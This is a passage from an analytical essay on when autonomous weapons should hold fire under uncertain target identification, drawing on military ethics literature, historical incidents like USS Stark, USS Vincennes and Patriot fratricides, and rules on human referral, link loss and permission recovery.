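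Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, limit this duty. They argue that an army must put civilians of its own state, and civilians under its control, ahead of its soldiers, but may put its soldiers ahead of other civilians. They reason that soldiers are citizens too, and many are conscripts. Walzer and Avishai Margalit reply by imagining a series of hostage rescues at a captured kibbutz. The hostages are Israelis, then American supporters of Israel, then American protesters against it, and finally Lebanese villagers. It seems wrong to them for the rescuers to take fewer risks for any of these groups, so they conclude that nationality should not matter.

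Luban agrees with Walzer and Margalit, and notes that the law does not distinguish between civilians by nationality either. The law also gives no figure for how much danger soldiers must accept, but they can't pass all of it on to civilians, because that would make the proportionality rule pointless.

The driver of an enemy dairy's tanker belongs to the group that Kasher and Yadlin rank last. Their ranking puts soldiers ahead of that driver, but it doesn't put machines ahead of the driver. If a second look at the target would risk only a drone, their argument gives no reason to skip it.

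### A machine with no life to defend

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument for restraint on these grounds. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he lists reasons why robots might one day behave better than soldiers, and the first is that they need not protect themselves when identification is uncertain. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint. A soldier may have to risk either killing a family or being blown up. A robot can wait until the people in the car are visible, and if the car contains a bomb, the army loses a robot rather than a soldier. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin calls this assuming risk on behalf of the noncombatant, something soldiers learn to do but often find hard in practice.

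Luban describes a trade-off in which an army can fight house to house, which endangers its soldiers, or use artillery and aircraft from a distance, which endangers civilians. He mentions that drones might make the distant option more discriminating, but sets this aside as science fiction. A drone that flies low to read the writing on a tanker weakens the trade-off, because it does part of the work of a soldier at close quarters without putting a soldier at risk.

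In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) proposes that soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required level of certainty, or hold their fire. They must then take further precautions, unless these would increase the risk to soldiers substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians. For example, soldiers who are already certain enough may skip a closer look that would cut the chance of killing a civilian by 5 percentage points but raise the chance of a soldier's death by 20 points. If a drone can take that look without putting anyone in danger, risk to soldiers can't justify skipping it.

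Arkin's evidence that robots could outperform soldiers is less helpful here. He relies on a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging property, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. These figures concern anger and abuse, and are little evidence of how often a well-meaning soldier misidentifies a target. A robot that never takes revenge could still mistake a milk tanker for an army truck. Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

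*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* defends Arkin's design, which blocks the weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies every programmed rule. It claims that a drone built this way would have carried the coordinates of protected buildings, and so would not have attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which an American aircraft destroyed in 2015. But the US military's investigation found that the aircraft had taken off without those coordinates loaded. A drone without them would have had to recognise the hospital from the air, and a default of not firing helps only when the software classifies the identification as uncertain.

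### When people depend on the weapon

Critics of Arkin can reply that an unmanned weapon has no life to lose but often protects people, and that those people bear the risk when it holds fire. A ship's gun protects the crew, for example, and a robot may escort an aid convoy or guard a camp.

Protecting people is a good reason to attack in doubt when a gun is defending a ship against missiles. The reason becomes weaker as more steps separate the possible target from the people in danger. A missile 20 seconds away will probably hit the ship unless something stops it. A fuel truck endangers soldiers only if the fuel reaches enemy tanks, the tanks use it in an attack, and the attack succeeds, and a commander may have other chances to intervene before then. An officer who cites protection as a reason to attack in doubt should be able to say who will die if the weapon waits, how soon, and whether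 anything else could still save them.

Drone losses also matter as they add up. An army that loses ten drones by sending them closer to identify targets has ten fewer to protect its troops, and an enemy may learn to lure them in. This can justify a limit on how many drones to risk, but one drone is still worth much less than a driver's life.

Another reply is that states might not build weapons that use the restraint Arkin describes. Arkin acknowledges that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse an order, and *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* admits that another military could make firing the default. Schmitt and Thurnher expect states to want autonomous weapons because they need fewer staff, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and can fight faster than people can. An army that buys drones for their speed will not want them to circle every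 doubtful truck. Ordinary tuning can also make a weapon less restrained, as with the search munition in the previous section, which became less selective as it neared the end of its flight.

These are good reasons to doubt Arkin's forecast that robots will treat civilians better than soldiers do, but they don't affect his point about what the weapon should do. A legal reviewer can check for this restraint by looking at how often the weapon re-examined targets in tests when it had the fuel to do so, and whether it required less certainty before attacking when it was under fire.

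### Killing someone who is probably a combatant

Philosophers have mostly discussed attacks on people, where the victim of a misidentification is the person the attacker meant to kill. What Haque calls the Balancing Approach resembles the legal sliding scale but also applies to the risk soldiers must take. He objects that it could permit soldiers to kill people who were almost certainly civilians.

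Haque argues that that approach overlooks two moral differences: killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and killing a civilian intentionally is worse than doing so unintentionally. On the supply road, an attacker who fires kills the driver of the milk tanker, while one who holds fire only fails to save the soldier at the front, so saving one soldier does not make up for killing one driver. A policy that kills 17 drivers to save 18 soldiers would save more lives than it takes but would very probably fail Haque's test.

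Haque therefore forbids soldiers to kill anyone they believe is a civilian or do not reasonably believe is a combatant. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises with the harm a mistake would cause. Except in rare cases, Haque would allow the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat only with conclusive reason to believe that the person is a combatant.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that a rule about beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. It proposes a minimum based on the preponderance of the evidence, under which the person must be more likely than not to be a combatant. It also argues that Haque double-counts the difference between killing and letting die if he uses it again above the minimum, and that this difference should carry little weight anyway when fighters owe special duties to their comrades.

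A standard about evidence suits a machine better, because software has no beliefs to assess. But "more likely than not" is a very low bar for killing someone. If 100 people each have a 55 per cent chance of being combatants, an attacker who kills them all will kill about 45 civilians. Duties to comrades could help explain why a frightened soldier puts a friend's life ahead of a stranger's, but they are harder to invoke for an officer who sets a threshold months before the mission, without knowing which comrades, if any, will be in danger.

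Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, looks at uncertainty from the victim's side. Allie, a demolition worker, destroys a building that has a 1 per cent chance of containing someone, and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In another version, she hears a voice that might be a television, so the chance is 80 per cent, but she destroys the building anyway and kills him. Lazar argues that the killing itself is worse in the second version, whereas many people would say that it is equally bad and that Allie is only more to blame.

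One of his reasons is respect. If Allie is sure to make a profit B from a demolition that has a probability p of killing someone, going ahead implies that she values avoiding that death at no more than B ÷ p. This limit is 100 times her profit when p is 1 per cent, but only 1.25 times her profit when p is 80 per cent, which is a gross insult to Bruce.

His other reason is security. By going ahead at 80 per cent, Allie shows that she would also do so at any lower risk, so Bruce's survival depends more on luck. This reason applies unusually well to autonomous weapons, because their makers write that readiness down and copy it into every weapon. If the drone attacks anything with at least an 83 per cent chance of being a military truck, the safety of every civilian with a similar tanker depends on the light, the mud and the camera angle, even on days when the drone attacks nobody.

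Lazar measures the risk by the probability that the agent sincerely assigns. But a commander may sincerely think that a score of 0.90 means a 10 per cent risk of hitting a civilian, when a proper test would have shown 40 per cent. On Lazar's measure, the killing is then less grave than if the commander had asked for the test and attacked anyway. For a weapon that an armed force had years to test, it makes more sense to use the probability that a proper test would have shown.

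Lazar, who also wrote *In Dubious Battle*, rejects the kind of fixed minimum Haque wants. But neither supports treating a probable civilian's death as an ordinary harm to accept in order to reach a valuable target.

### Whether a machine should make this judgement at all

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016) that autonomous weapons are unlawful regardless of how often they make mistakes. They compare an attack to an official's use of state power over an individual. An official who must exercise discretion cannot apply a fixed rule without considering the case. Likewise, they argue, a state must keep exercising discretion until it attacks, and a weapon can't do this because people settled its responses in advance.

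Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* defends autonomous weapons by quoting a remark that human decisions made beforehand control the machine's "inner deliberation". If the machine only carries out its programming, Heller argues, then a human has decided to kill. That decision covers a class of targets, but so do many other decisions that nobody considers unethical. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range. Soldiers use barrage fire to fill an area without aiming at anyone in particular.

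Both sides accept that people decide in advance and in general terms. Heller thinks this is enough, while Lieblich and Benvenisti think someone must still be able to consider the particular target. Heller's examples of submarines and barrage fire don't settle the matter for the supply road, where the weapon has to distinguish between neighbours in similar trucks. Civilians rarely travel by submarine, and barrage fire is lawful only where the attacker has grounds to treat the area itself as a military objective.

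Heller is more convincing about how human discretion works in practice. Soldiers in a firefight rarely have time to reflect on the person in front of them, and fear, fatigue and bias distort the judgements they do make. He also rejects the argument that killing is honourable only if the killer risks death too. Lieblich and Benvenisti also reject it, because it would rule out cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing.

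Their own objection is much weaker if the weapon stands down when in doubt, because a driver can be left alone without individual consideration. It still applies when the software gives a civilian object a high score. A person watching the video might notice children in a bus that matches the target profile perfectly and call off the attack for a reason nobody thought to program. The objection is therefore a good argument for human review of attacks, especially when there is time for it, but not for requiring human approval to abstain.

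### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the US Navy's investigation.

The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour. An American radar plane had reported it, and Stark tracked it on its own radar as it flew down the Gulf and then turned towards the ship. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and its aircraft often flew past American ships on their way to attack tankers. The officers did not consider this one a threat. They sent radio warnings only in the last few minutes, and the pilot did not reply. The ship's sensors gave no clear warning of the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one seconds before it hit.

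Stark had a Phalanx gun that could have fired on its own, but it was on standby. Switching it on might not have saved the ship, because the superstructure blocks part of the gun's field of fire. The crew never fired a weapon. The Navy removed the captain from command and reprimanded both him and the officer then in charge of the ship's weapons, and both men left the service. The United States revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf to stress that captains could act against a threatening aircraft before it fired.

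The attack on the USS Stark is the best illustration of how holding fire can kill. The crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi and held fire because they misjudged what its pilot would do, not because they doubted its identity. Better aircraft recognition would have given them no new information, whereas an active Phalanx would at least have reacted to the missiles, if it could detect them and had a clear shot.

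### USS Vincennes, 1988

Less than 14 months later, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain ordered his crew to fire two missiles at what he believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

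Vincennes carried the Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the system's recorded data with what the crew remembered. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with military aircraft. Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings, many on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and received no answer.

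The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had concluded from his own ship's information that the aircraft was not a threat. Fogarty's report attributed part of the error on Vincennes to "scenario fulfilment", in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted new information to fit. Arkin cites the case as an example of a human failing that robots need not share.

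He is right that a computer using the recorded altitude would not have confused climbing with descending, but an autonomous Aegis might still have shot down the airliner. The system tracked the aircraft correctly, and people had to judge what it was. If programmers had set the system to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within a certain distance, it could have read every number correctly and still killed 290 people. The altitude and the civilian code would have protected the airliner only if the firing rule had taken them into account.

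Fogarty recommended that the large screens on Aegis ships be able to show altitude, which the crew had to read from small numerical displays. He also called for more training in making decisions under stress and better coordination with civilian air traffic. The Navy did not discipline the captain. Its investigators accepted that he had reason to feel threatened, given the gunfight and the false reports from his crew. An unmanned ship in the same place could have let the aircraft come closer, and at worst the Navy would have lost the ship.

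### Patriot, 2003

Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition jets. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

In the first case, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of how it was flying. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft, and Britain's Board of Inquiry thought its transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so they knew less than they should have about the aircraft around them.

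The Board criticised Patriot's targeting criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although Iraq was known to have few kinds. Narrower criteria might have excluded the Tornado, but they would also have made the battery a little more vulnerable to an unexpected weapon. The people who chose the broad criteria therefore shifted some of the risk from Patriot crews to allied pilots.

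In the second case, Patriot radars showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The system began the engagement automatically when an officer ordered launchers to ready status, so the crew made no separate decision to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, and that crews had learned to trust the software. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, so they potentially had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Counting the nine missiles and the two jets, 2 of 11 engagements were mistaken, although any one aircraft was very unlikely to be hit. The Board recommended better identification equipment, better links between air-defence units, and more control by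 the operators.

### Missiles, vehicles and people

None of these cases provides an error rate for autonomous weapons, because people made or shared most of the decisions. Inquiries also follow disasters, not the days when a crew rightly ignored a doubtful aircraft or an automatic gun rightly fired. The cases are more useful for showing which mistakes an armed force has just been punished for, and a sensible threshold for firing should not shift with the latest disaster. After Stark, American captains had reason to fear waiting too long, and the next famous mistake was firing too soon.

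The right balance also depends on what the weapon attacks.

| | Incoming missiles | Vehicles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is in danger if the weapon waits** | The crew or town in the missile's path, within seconds | Usually people some distance away, hours or days later | Often nobody, unless the person is about to attack |
| **Time for another look** | Almost none | Often minutes | Often minutes, but less in a firefight |
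| **Likely victims of a false positive** | Crews and passengers of aircraft | Civilian drivers and passengers | The person attacked |
| **Reasonable default in doubt** | Fire if the profile excludes aircraft with people on board | Stand down | Stand down |

The strongest case for attacking in doubt is defence against missiles. The people the weapon protects will probably die if it wrongly holds fire, and the target profile can be narrow. Schmitt and Thurnher describe how Phalanx uses criteria such as speed and altitude. In 2013 the only lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon planned were supervised systems of this sort, which defend crewed vehicles and installations at close range.

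If the profile is broad enough to include aircraft with people on board, this argument for firing mostly no longer holds. A person should then have to approve the attack, and an unidentified aircraft should be treated as a reason to check rather than as a threat. Supervision is also useful for missiles, though it may come too late to prevent the first mistake. Scharre (2016) warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a malfunctioning weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A person who has to approve each attack can stop the weapon after the first mistake.

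Attacks on vehicles fall in between. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons could already attack military vehicles lawfully in limited situations where no civilians are present. A false positive there would waste a munition or hit a friendly vehicle. Where civilians drive similar vehicles, a weapon that can't identify one should stand down, because waiting usually puts nobody in immediate danger. The most plausible exception is a launcher that has raised its rockets towards a town. The raised rockets are evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, as well as a reason to act quickly. The weapon should still need a minimum level of certainty before attacking, since a crane can also raise a long arm.

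The case for standing down is strongest when the possible target is a person. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* supports autonomous weapons, but says that a robot sentry at a checkpoint would need far more sophisticated recognition than a missile that only has to tell tanks from passenger cars. Arkin lists recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, among the "profound technological challenges". Haque would require conclusive reasons before a targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat, but a match between a body and a target profile is conclusive only about shape and movement.

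If a gunman fires at a robot alone in the street, the robot can back away or risk being hit. The decision is harder when the gunman is firing at soldiers or civilians, because they could be killed while the robot waits. If the robot is escorting a patrol, someone in the patrol is usually close enough to see the gunman and decide whether the robot should fire.

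## What the weapon should do when it is not certain

A drone that holds fire is still in the air with a live warhead, so whoever sets its rules must also decide what it does next. It can keep watching the vehicle, look from another position, ask a person, move on to another vehicle, fly home or end its mission. These forms of abstention have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| Action | What it needs | What it costs | How it can fail |
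|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep watching** | Fuel, time and a clear view | Delay, and other vehicles pass unseen | The same view repeats the same mistake |
| **Use another angle or sensor** | Fuel, room to move, perhaps a second sensor | Delay and more exposure to enemy fire | The software knows little about the new angle, or both sensors share a weakness |
| **Ask a person** | A radio link, a usable picture and someone free to look at it | Delay and the operator's attention | The person approves without checking, or the answer comes too late |
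| **Go on to another object** | More objects within the permitted area | A missed target, if the first object was a lawful one | The next object may be just as doubtful |
| **Return** | Fuel for the trip, navigation and a safe landing place | Less time to search | The drone crashes, or lands armed among its own side's troops |
| **End the mission harmlessly** | Empty ground or water, and a way to disarm the warhead | The drone | The warhead stays live where civilians may find it |

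The best choice depends on the reason for the doubt. If a tree hides half the truck, another angle should help. If the object is a combine harvester and the software was never trained to recognise one, another angle may produce another wrong score, while a person could recognise it at a glance. If the doubt is about who is using a bus, a better picture won't help the software or a person, so the drone should leave the bus alone unless someone has other information.

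### How a second look can make things worse

The fuel-truck drone in the invented example scored a vehicle at 0.83, circled, scored it at 0.94 and attacked. This looks careful, but it gives every civilian tanker two chances to pass for a military truck. If errors on the two looks are independent, the result at a threshold of 0.90 depends heavily on how the drone combines them:

| Rule | Military trucks attacked, out of 100 | Civilian tankers attacked, out of 100 |
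|---|---|---|
| One look | 60 | 4 |
| Two looks, attack if either score passes | 84 | 7.8 |
| Two looks, attack only if both scores pass | 36 | 0.2 |

On the road with 5 military trucks and 100 civilian tankers, 57 per cent of attacks are wrong after one look. The share rises to 65 per cent if either of two scores is enough to attack, and falls to about 8 per cent if both must pass.

Continuous watching can be worse still. Suppose the drone takes a reading every second and attacks on the first one above 0.90, and each reading has a 4 per cent chance of scoring a civilian tanker that high. If the readings were independent, the drone would attack 71 per cent of the civilian tankers it watched for thirty seconds. Readings from one position are mostly alike, so the real figure would be lower, but watching for longer doesn't by itself protect civilians if a single high score triggers an attack.

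Developers can avoid this by combining all the scores, including the low ones, into one estimate that allows for how similar the views were. Testers then need to measure errors over the whole sequence of looks the drone will take, rather than on single images.

### Waiting, moving on and coming down

Some weapons lose almost nothing by waiting. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. Anchored in deep water, it listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo only when it detected the right kind of sound. If a submarine's identification was uncertain, the mine could stay where it was.

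Other weapons have almost no time to wait. The CBU-105, an American bomb, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles, and each looks for an armoured vehicle as it falls. A submunition that finds none cannot circle or return, so its makers designed it to destroy itself.

Loitering munitions and other search weapons fall in between, because they can skip one object and look for another. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to where its crew expected an enemy ship. If it detected no target there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The Navy never used it in combat. A longer search also adds risk, because it brings the weapon near more objects that it could mistake for a target.

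That risk helped to end LOCAAS, a small American weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of targets. Its tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something else to attack.

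Returning takes fuel that the drone could have used to search. Suppose it can fly for 60 minutes and the road is 20 minutes away. It can search for 40 minutes if it doesn't have to come back, but only 20 if it does. But a drone that returns unused can be flown again, so its makers have much less reason to let the threshold fall late in the flight.

Some one-way weapons can also break off an attack very late. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, advertises that an operator can wave off its Switchblade munition during an attack and send it around for another attempt. This needs a working link and an operator who is still watching.

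If a drone can't return, it has to come down somewhere with its explosive. The 1996 protocol on landmines addresses a similar problem. Of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 1 in 10 may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. This standard does not apply to drones, but a reviewer could ask for a similar one. If 1,000 drones end their missions without attacking and the disarming mechanism fails in 1 per cent of them, the force has left 10 live warheads on the ground. The calculation of civilian harm should include these warheads, even though they did not result from misidentification.

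### The American rule: terminate or ask

Directive 3000.09 covers part of this choice. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other operational limits that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The original 2012 text included only the time limit. Scharre reads the 2023 text as barring the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

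The fuel-truck drone has one hour and ten kilometres of road. If it is following a truck it is unsure about when the hour ends or the truck turns off the road, it must break off or ask its operator for more time or space. The provision does not specify what breaking off involves, so the drone could comply by flying home or by coming down in a field.

The provision does not mention doubtful identification either. A drone that destroys a milk tanker on the right road and within the hour has kept to the limits on place and time. But "operational constraints", the directive's term for the remaining limits, is broad enough to include an attack threshold. A commander could make this explicit by listing the threshold as a limit in the mission order. The rule would then clearly cover a vehicle that scored 0.83, and the drone would have to leave it alone or request operator input.

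The wording may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have become public by early December 2026, though an unpublished one may exist.

Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary in June about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He says the current procedures ensure the ability to terminate, among other things, and asks how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version curtailed human judgement over the use of force. The memorandum gives some reason to expect the terminate-or-ask rule to survive, because it requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. But people can't monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link, so a rule of this kind has to be in the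 drone before launch.

### Asking a person

A referral adds information if the operator has evidence that the software lacks. The operator might have that morning's reconnaissance photographs, or have heard on another channel that families are returning to the road. If the operator gets only the same blurred image, labeled "military fuel truck", and a few seconds to answer, the referral may add an approval but no information.

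Suppose the drone refers 100 doubtful vehicles to an operator, of which 50 are military trucks and 50 are civilian tankers. An operator with good photographs and enough time approves attacks on 40 of the trucks and 5 of the tankers, so 11 per cent of the attacks are wrong. If the operator approves everything, half of the attacks are wrong, the same share as if the drone had attacked all 100 without referring them. If a busy operator checks half of the referrals properly and approves the rest unread, 38 per cent are wrong. In all three cases, the records would show that a person had approved every attack.

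Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it. Operators could easily come to trust a drone whose recommendations are usually right, as Patriot crews trusted their missile system in 2003, because each uneventful approval makes the next check seem less necessary.

How much the software's recommendation sways operators will depend on the operators, the display and the time available, so an armed force should measure this for the system it means to use. It could show one group of operators recordings of vehicles with the software's recommendation, and a similar group the same recordings without it, all under the time limit they would have on a mission. Many of the recommendations should be wrong, because the force would learn very little from agreement with correct ones, since an operator who approves everything would agree with those too.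 If operators without the software reject 45 of 50 civilian tankers, and those who see a false "military" label reject only 30, the label accounts for about 15 of the second group's 20 wrongful approvals.

The request could be designed so that the operator identifies the vehicle before seeing the software's answer. The drone could also send the earlier low scores and the reason for the uncertainty, so that the operator knows what to look for.

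People also make many mistakes without a machine's advice. In an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that Work cites, misidentified targets caused about half of all civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, and human operators made most of the misidentifications. Work expects AI to reduce such errors, but the figures don't show that it would. People were making most of the identifications in that war, so they would have made most of the mistakes even if they were better at it than software. The figures do show that a referral should not count as verification merely because a human answered it.

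Workload limits how much human review can help. CSIS estimates that a typical strike in Ukraine with one small piloted drone takes three to six people. Autonomous weapons are appealing largely because they would let one person supervise many drones instead. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each refers a vehicle every four minutes, the operator receives a new request every 12 seconds on average. Either the drones must refer fewer vehicles and let the rest go, or the force needs more operators.

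Someone must also decide what the drone does if the operator doesn't answer. A drone that needs approval will not attack, but one that the operator only monitors and can veto will. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a coming shift toward the second arrangement, from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (quoted in a Bloomberg report published by NDTV). A veto makes sense against a salvo of missiles that arrives faster than people can approve each shot. Work describes Patriot and Aegis as able to return quickly to human control, which is valuable when friendly aircraft are near. But a veto is a poor arrangement when the target is a truck that the drone has not identified with certainty, because an overloaded operator who misses the request would in effect have approved the attack.

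### When the radio link is lost

CSIS reports that most drones in use today fall out of the sky or drift off course when they lose their communications link. An autonomous weapon can keep flying without one, but its operators can no longer check a doubtful vehicle for it, call it off, or signal that a ceasefire has begun.

Losing the link provides no evidence about the truck below, so a vehicle at 0.83 stays at 0.83. If the drone would have asked a person, it should now look again or let the vehicle go. The cost formula does allow a small change for vehicles that are very nearly certain. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, the drone could attack without asking at about 0.995, and that threshold would drop to 0.99 once it could no longer defer to a person. Keeping the higher threshold is safer, because it would be hard to justify a weapon that attacked more readily when nobody could supervise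 it.

Information from before the break can also go out of date. Suppose the drone loses contact ten minutes into its hour, and a curfew on the road ends twenty minutes later. The commander knew about the curfew before launch and could have ordered the drone to stop attacking when the curfew ended unless someone renewed its permission. Where civilian movements are harder to predict, permission to attack could lapse a fixed number of minutes after the last contact. At sea, far from any shipping lane, that period could be much longer.

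Semi-autonomous weapons face a stricter limit. Under the 2012 directive, which Work quotes, a semi-autonomous drone may continue towards the truck its operator chose after its video link fails, but if it loses that truck, it may not pick another. A drone that could choose its own targets would need approval as an autonomous weapon.

If the commander expects the drone to lose contact with its operator, the plan should not rely on the operator's reply. A reviewer can ask what the drone would do if it lost contact one minute after launch. If the mission would then be too dangerous for civilians, a promise to refer doubtful cases to an operator does little to make it acceptable.

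### When permission to attack should return

Loss of contact is one of several things that can remove the grounds for an attack. Smoke can hide the vehicle, or satellite navigation can fail so that the drone cannot determine whether it is inside its permitted area. Any sensible rule would then withdraw its permission to attack. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that permission should lapse at once when the evidence degrades, and return only after good evidence has persisted, an independent source has confirmed it, or an operator has given new input.

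His example is a weapon that gets one clean image after thirty seconds of corrupted ones. The timeline below adds invented numbers. The fuel-truck drone takes one reading per second. It has identified a truck and is waiting for it to pass a farmhouse when smoke drifts across the road. The recovery rule in this example restores permission to attack after ten good readings in a row.

| Time | Reading | Without the recovery rule | With the recovery rule |
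|---|---|---|---|
| Second 0 | 0.94, clear view | Permission to attack | Permission to attack |
| Seconds 1 to 30 | 0.30 to 0.70, smoke | No permission | No permission |
| Second 31 | 0.95, apparently clear | Permission returns and the drone attacks | No permission, one good reading so far |
| Seconds 32 to 40, if the smoke returns | Below 0.90 | The attack has already begun | No permission, and the count starts again |
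| Seconds 32 to 40, if the view stays clear | Above 0.90 | The attack has already begun | Permission returns at second 40 |

If the view stays clear, the rule delays the attack by nine seconds. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour travels 125 metres in that time and might reach cover or another house. If the smoke returns, the rule has prevented an attack based on only one of the last 31 readings, and that reading may have been of a different vehicle that came out of the smoke.

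The rule also prevents what Oktenli calls permission flapping. Without it, a drone whose score wavered between 0.89 and 0.91 would gain and lose permission every few seconds, and would attack during one of the moments when it had permission. Thermostats avoid the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

Repeated high scores are a weaker safeguard than independent confirmation. If smoke makes the scores jump about at random, a civilian tanker will almost never score above 0.90 ten times in a row. But if the tanker looks like a military truck from that side, the tenth reading will repeat the mistake in the first. On a road that civilians use, the drone should need a view from another direction, a different kind of sensor or an operator's confirmation before it regains permission. Oktenli lets that choice depend on the mission, and he accepts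 that a short-range defence against many missiles needs a different recovery rule from a munition near civilians. If a missile is 20 seconds away, a ten-second wait would use half the time left.

He adds that permission to attack should apply only to the evidence it was based on. If the drone loses track of the truck, or if its navigation or software version changes before it attacks, the permission should lapse. This would handle Farrell's problem of the two trucks that pass under a bridge together, because the drone would have to make a new identification of the truck that comes out in front, whatever it had concluded before the bridge.

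Oktenli wants designers to settle in advance what a drone may still do after it loses permission to attack, such as navigate, keep following the truck, pass on what it sees or go to a set place. This limits what an enemy gains by jamming the drone, though the enemy may still jam an area to stop the drone from attacking there.

Oktenli offers an argument but no test results. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tested a comparable rule in a simulation of software agents, which lost authority quickly and regained it under separate conditions. The rule restricted an agent at once when its performance dropped suddenly, but the restriction never triggered when the same decline was gradual. The agent then kept too much authority for most of the decline, longer than under a rule that treated loss and recovery alike. The agents were not weapons, but fog that thickens over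 ten minutes could cause the same failure in a drone that reacts only to sudden changes. The drone also needs a fixed minimum view quality below which it may not attack, however slowly the view got worse.

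## How an enemy can exploit a cautious weapon

A drone that holds fire when a target's identity is uncertain gives the enemy a reason to create uncertainty. A weapon's exploitability is how much an enemy who knows or guesses its rule can gain by changing what the weapon perceives. The enemy can learn the rule without a copy of the software. If army trucks painted like dairy trucks keep getting through and plain green ones do not, the drivers will work it out.

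Soldiers can make a target look protected by disguising it as civilian, marking it with a red cross, or pretending to surrender. The software may then score a real target so low that a small change to the attack threshold makes no difference. Soldiers can also use smoke, netting, radio interference or a changed outline to make a target hard to identify at all. Human shields are real civilians beside a real target, so the weapon may identify the target correctly and still hold fire to avoid killing them.

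### What the law forbids the enemy to do

Hiding is lawful under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*), which lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as permitted ruses of war.

The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary to rely on a legal protection in order to betray that trust. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* gives the example of soldiers who use a white flag to lure their enemy into the open. Feigning wounds or civilian status can also be perfidy.

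An army truck painted as a milk tanker is a harder case, because it may deliver its fuel and drive home without harming anyone. *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their T-shirts* (Bouchié de Belle, 2008) explains that Article 37 covers only deception meant to kill, wound or capture an enemy. It also cites an author who would permit such deception if it affected only military objects and no enemy combatant. A drone is a military object, so a disguise that only gets a truck past an unmanned weapon may not violate Article 37. Article 37 also refers to an adversary's "confidence", which a computer doesn't have, though the people who programmed it to spare civilians arguably do.

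Other articles close part of the gap. Article 44(3) requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, but a routine fuel delivery may not count as either. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross and similar emblems even if no one is hurt. A false red cross on the fuel truck is therefore clearly unlawful, but the legality of a false dairy sign is much more debatable.

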